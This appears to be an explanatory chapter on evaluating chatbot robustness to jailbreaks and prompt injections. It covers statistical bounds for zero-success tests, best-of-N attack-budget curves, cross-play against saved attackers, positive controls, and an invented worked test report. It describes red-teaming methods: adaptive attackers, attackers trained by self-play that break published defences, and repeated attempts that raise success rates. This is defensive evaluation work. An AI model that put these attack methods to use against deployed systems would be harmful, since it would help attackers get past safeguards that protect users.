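The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, before KataGo's switch to transformer networks. According to KataGo's training log, the first official release with transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in August. The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

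The log's strength ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether the new networks resist ring attacks. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that the new architecture alone fixes the problem. But KataGo's transformers are much stronger than that program and come from a training run that began adding ring positions in 2022, so we can't assume the older win rates apply to them.

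## Turn the test results into a claim

The May 2023 KataGo network, playing with search, beat the original ring attacker every time but lost 47% of its games to a new one. It was therefore accurate to call the network robust to the original attacker, but not to ring attacks in general. A chatbot developer has to make the same choice between narrower and broader claims, and the table lists five, from weakest to strongest.

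| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against the training attacker | The final attacker's success rate on new requests | A high rate when the same attacker tries again |
| Safe against all saved attackers | A cross-play table, with the worst cells rerun | One old attacker that succeeds |
| Safe against fresh attackers up to a stated budget | Several attackers trained against the frozen defender, positive controls, and a count of attempts and compute | An attacker that succeeds within the budget |
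| Within ε of equilibrium | A ceiling on what the best possible attacker achieves, and a floor under the value of the game | An attacker that beats the value by more than ε |
| Safe on every prompt | A proof covering every prompt and every reply the defender might give | One harmful reply |

The claims in the first three rows need to define "safe" with a number, such as "at most 2% of attempts succeed", and name the judge that scored the attempts. The equilibrium claim is about exploitability. If no attacker can succeed more than 12% of the time and no defender can hold attackers below 10%, exploitability is at most 2 percentage points.

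### What zero successes show

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, which is roughly 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on that attacker's rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

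The bootstrap, a common way of computing error bars, fails when no attack succeeds, because resampling results that are all zeros always gives zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, points this out and gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% on the success rate for a test with no successes. This matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 100 attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts on each of 30 requests make 300 attempts but cover only 30 requests. Even if none succeeds, the defender could still fail every time on up to 9.5% of all requests. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, a 1% bound becomes 2%.

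The bound applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) includes a clear example. The security firm Gray Swan ran two versions of its Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks were prompt injections, or instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking enabled, the older attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, so its true rate was probably below about 0.4%. The newer version, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47%. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 36.

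Gray Swan optimised both attackers on the test scenarios, so real attackers would probably do worse. The bound on the older attacker was still correct, but it didn't predict how well the newer one would do.

Results can also vary between runs of the same attacker. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran one attacker against the same weak defence three times, for 30 rounds each. It succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. If every round had the same 13% chance of success, a run of 30 failures would happen about 1.4% of the time, so the rounds within a run probably weren't independent.

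If three freshly trained attackers all fail, that counts as three training runs, however many attempts each attacker makes. Even if a new run had a 63% chance of finding a weakness, all three would miss it about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 63%. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 failed runs, and it would apply only to attackers trained the same way.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selected subset, automated search broke 69% of the scenarios, while human participants together broke all of them.

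### Repeated attempts

Someone who can try k times, with the same independent chance p each time, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Keeping that chance down to 5% requires a success rate of no more than about 0.05% per attempt, and demonstrating that takes around 5,800 attempts without a success.

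The equilibrium in the three-attack game looks even worse by this measure. Drawing a defence at random for each query limits a single attempt to a 45% success rate, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 1 − 0.55^5 = 95% of the time. Keeping one secret defence for all five attempts doesn't help, because an attacker who rotates through the three attacks then succeeds 97% of the time. An equilibrium of the one-attempt game only limits the success rate of a single attempt, so if real users can retry, the developer has to analyse a game with retries.

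The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and these errors are independent, 63% of requests will appear broken after 100 attempts each, even on a perfectly safe model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found that all 50 requests eventually succeeded. A Qwen3 judge that looked at the content of the replies found that half of the requests did. With only one reply per request, both methods had given a success rate of 0%.

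### Attack-budget curves

An attack-budget curve shows how the success rate grows with the attacker's attempts, queries or compute. The table gives recent measurements, counting a request or scenario as a success if at least one attempt on it works. The first row gives Gray Swan benchmark results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The next two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), and the last comes from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, as scored by the Qwen3 judge.

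| Target and attack | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer, original attacker | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer, stronger attacker | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, undisguised requests | 0% | – | 50% | – |

If attempts were independent, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would rise from 4.7% at one attempt to 38% at 10 and 99% at 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, most likely because some targets are much harder than others and still hold out after attacks have succeeded on the easy ones.

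Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict success at budgets too large to test. They assume that the success probability varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets, the share of requests that survive N attempts is then roughly

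(share that survive n attempts) × (n/N)^α,

where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. For Opus 4.5, the last two points on the curve give an α of about 0.25. The share of survivors would then fall from 37% at 100 attempts to about 21% at 1,000, for a success rate of 79%.

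That last step is uncertain. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that α rises slowly with the budget instead of staying constant, in which case 79% would be too low. *Depth, Not Breadth* found many requests that never succeeded in 100 attempts, and had to add a group with a success probability of exactly zero. If such a group exists, the curve eventually stops rising and 79% could be too high. The dispute is about requests that succeed far less than once in 100 attempts, and 100 attempts provide very little information about them.

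All three models also assume that attempts don't build on one another, but an attacker may learn from its failures. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a fixed attacker model at OpenAI succeeded more often with the same number of queries when it could see the results of its earlier attempts, and this advantage was greatest at large query budgets. A curve from independent attempts can therefore understate what a patient attacker would achieve.

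A claim also has to state what the budget counts. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons leave each attack at its original search settings, so the attacks get different numbers of calls to the target, which can change their ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack based on simple text changes did worse than a specialised attacker with one attempt but better with 15.

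### When a flat curve is informative

Claude Opus 4.6's attack success curve against the original computer-use attacker was flat, at 0% for both 1 and 200 attempts. A stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, so the flat curve showed only that the original attacker couldn't find a successful attack.

Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same ten tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent. One attacker was GPT-5.5, and the other was GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 trained by self-play against many defenders. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Anyone who had run only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the agent was secure on the remaining tasks.

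A flat curve is stronger evidence if the same attacker, given the same extra budget, keeps improving against a control of similar difficulty. That shows the attacker can still use the budget, so its lack of progress is more likely due to the defender. It also helps if attackers that work in different ways level off at about the same success rate, and if that rate is above zero.

The control has to resemble the real system closely. Shen and colleagues included a deliberately weak filter, and one attacker got past it in 21 of 30 rounds when it protected a small Mistral model. The attacker never succeeded when the same filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another run, the weak filter blocked nothing but still had a perfect defence rate, because the chatbot behind it refused all 30 attacks. A claim about a filter therefore needs a test with a chatbot that would comply with the attacks if the filter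 weren't there.

### Where upper bounds can come from

Tests against attackers give only lower bounds on the defender's worst case. An evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. The two strongest claims in the ladder require an upper bound, which can come from three main sources.

An **exact best response** gives the worst case itself, as it did in limit poker. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, and nobody knows a shortcut for language like the one that made the poker calculation feasible.

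**Regret bounds** cover only the average strategy, not the last defender, which developers usually deploy. They also require the attacker's regret to be small. Showing this requires knowing how well the best single attack does, which is the original problem.

Certificates prove safety for a restricted set of inputs. Suppose a filter detects 93% of plain harmful requests, and an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The filter can check the full prompt and each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and block the prompt if any version looks harmful. One of these 21 versions is always the original request, so the added tokens can't push the detection rate below 93%.

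This is a real guarantee, but the certificate doesn't cover reworded requests, so an attacker can use one to get around it. The filter also blocks more harmless prompts, because each one now has 21 chances to set off a false alarm. If each check has an independent 1% error rate, the filter would block 19% of harmless prompts.

None of these methods yet covers open-ended prompts. It is often easier to bound what the system can do than what the model will say. A chatbot with no access to customer records can't leak them, whatever the prompt. This approach doesn't work when the text itself is the harm, as with weapon instructions.

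### Equilibrium and safety can come apart

Training can reach equilibrium and still produce an unsafe defender. The equal mix in the three-attack game, for example, lets 45% of attacks through. If the payoff counts only harm, training can also produce a useless defender, such as a chatbot that refuses everything. That chatbot meets the strongest claim in the ladder, so every claim should come with the share of harmless prompts that the defender answers.

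Conversely, a defender can be away from equilibrium and still be the better choice. In the game with the general defence, the penalised defender was 4.9 points from equilibrium, but its worst case of 24.9% was much better than the 45% at the exact equilibrium of the game without that defence.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, may be a practical example. Wallace and colleagues support their case for it with measured attack rates, not convergence. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in a prompt-injection exercise on scenarios it hadn't trained on. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people; the one apparent success was a grading error. On held-out attacks and task types, including the strongest attacks GPT-Red had found, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from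 solved", which seems right given that range.

Whether such a model is good enough depends on the harm and on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the company closes an account after three attempts. An attacker with one account then has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker with 20 accounts has a 70% chance. That risk may be acceptable for rude replies but not for help with a weapon.

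### A worked test report

The following test report is invented. A company has trained a chatbot against an attacker and wants to announce that the chatbot is "robust to jailbreaks".

In the last round of the training log, the attacker succeeded in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%. Its true success rate is below about 3.2% with 95% confidence. So far, the company can claim only that the defender resists the attacker it trained against.

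To build the cross-play table, the company plays ten saved attackers against the final defender, with 300 attempts each. The third attacker has the highest success rate, at 4%. The highest of ten noisy results is likely to be an overestimate, so the company reruns that attacker with 1,000 new attempts and gets 2.5%. Later attackers also do better than earlier ones against an outside model, so the low matched rate isn't due to a collapsed attacker. The company finds no sign that the defender has forgotten how to resist earlier attackers, and can now claim that it resists all the company's saved attackers.

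The company freezes the chatbot, including its system prompt and sampling temperature, and trains three new attackers against it with twice the original attacker's compute. As positive controls, a colleague plants an easy weakness in one copy of the chatbot and a hard one in another, and the attackers train against these copies too. Each attacker then makes one attempt at each of 500 new requests.

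| Attacker | Real defender | Easy planted weakness | Hard planted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained from a model without safety training | 3% | 84% | 4% |
| B: continued from the last training attacker | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| C: searches for attacks and learns from the results | 9% | 88% | 35% |

Attacker B missed both planted weaknesses, so its 2% is almost no evidence of robustness. Attacker A's 3% is some evidence against easy weaknesses. Attacker C, the only one that found the hard weakness, also did best against the real defender. It succeeded on 80 of 1,000 further requests (8%). Human reviewers agreed that all 80 replies were harmful and found no harm in 300 replies that the judge had passed, so missed cases probably add less than 1 percentage point.

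Attacker C's success rate rises from 8% with one attempt per request to 22% with 10 and 37% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 57% at 10 attempts, so some requests are much easier to break than others. The rate is still rising at 100 attempts, so the company has no basis for a claim about 1,000.

The curve for training compute looks better. With half, the same and twice the original attacker's compute, attacker C's success rate on a single attempt against the real defender was 6%, 8% and 8%. Against the hard planted weakness, it was 5%, 18% and 35%. Extra compute was still improving the attacker, so its lack of progress against the real defender is moderately good evidence that somewhat more training of the same kind wouldn't help much.

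If the payoff counts only harm, the chatbot can guarantee a harm rate of zero by refusing everything, so the value of the game is zero. Exploitability is then at least attacker C's true rate, which is above 6.6% with 95% confidence. The tests therefore refute any claim that the chatbot is within 5 points of equilibrium in that game, even though the rate in the training log was flat at 2%.

**Usefulness.** The chatbot answers 96% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so it doesn't owe its results to blanket refusal.

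The company can't write "robust to jailbreaks". It can write this:

> We trained three new attackers against the finished chatbot, using twice the original attacker's compute. The best one obtained a harmful answer to 8% of requests on the first attempt and 37% within 100 attempts, and the rate was still rising. We tested only single prompts in English. The chatbot answered 96% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.
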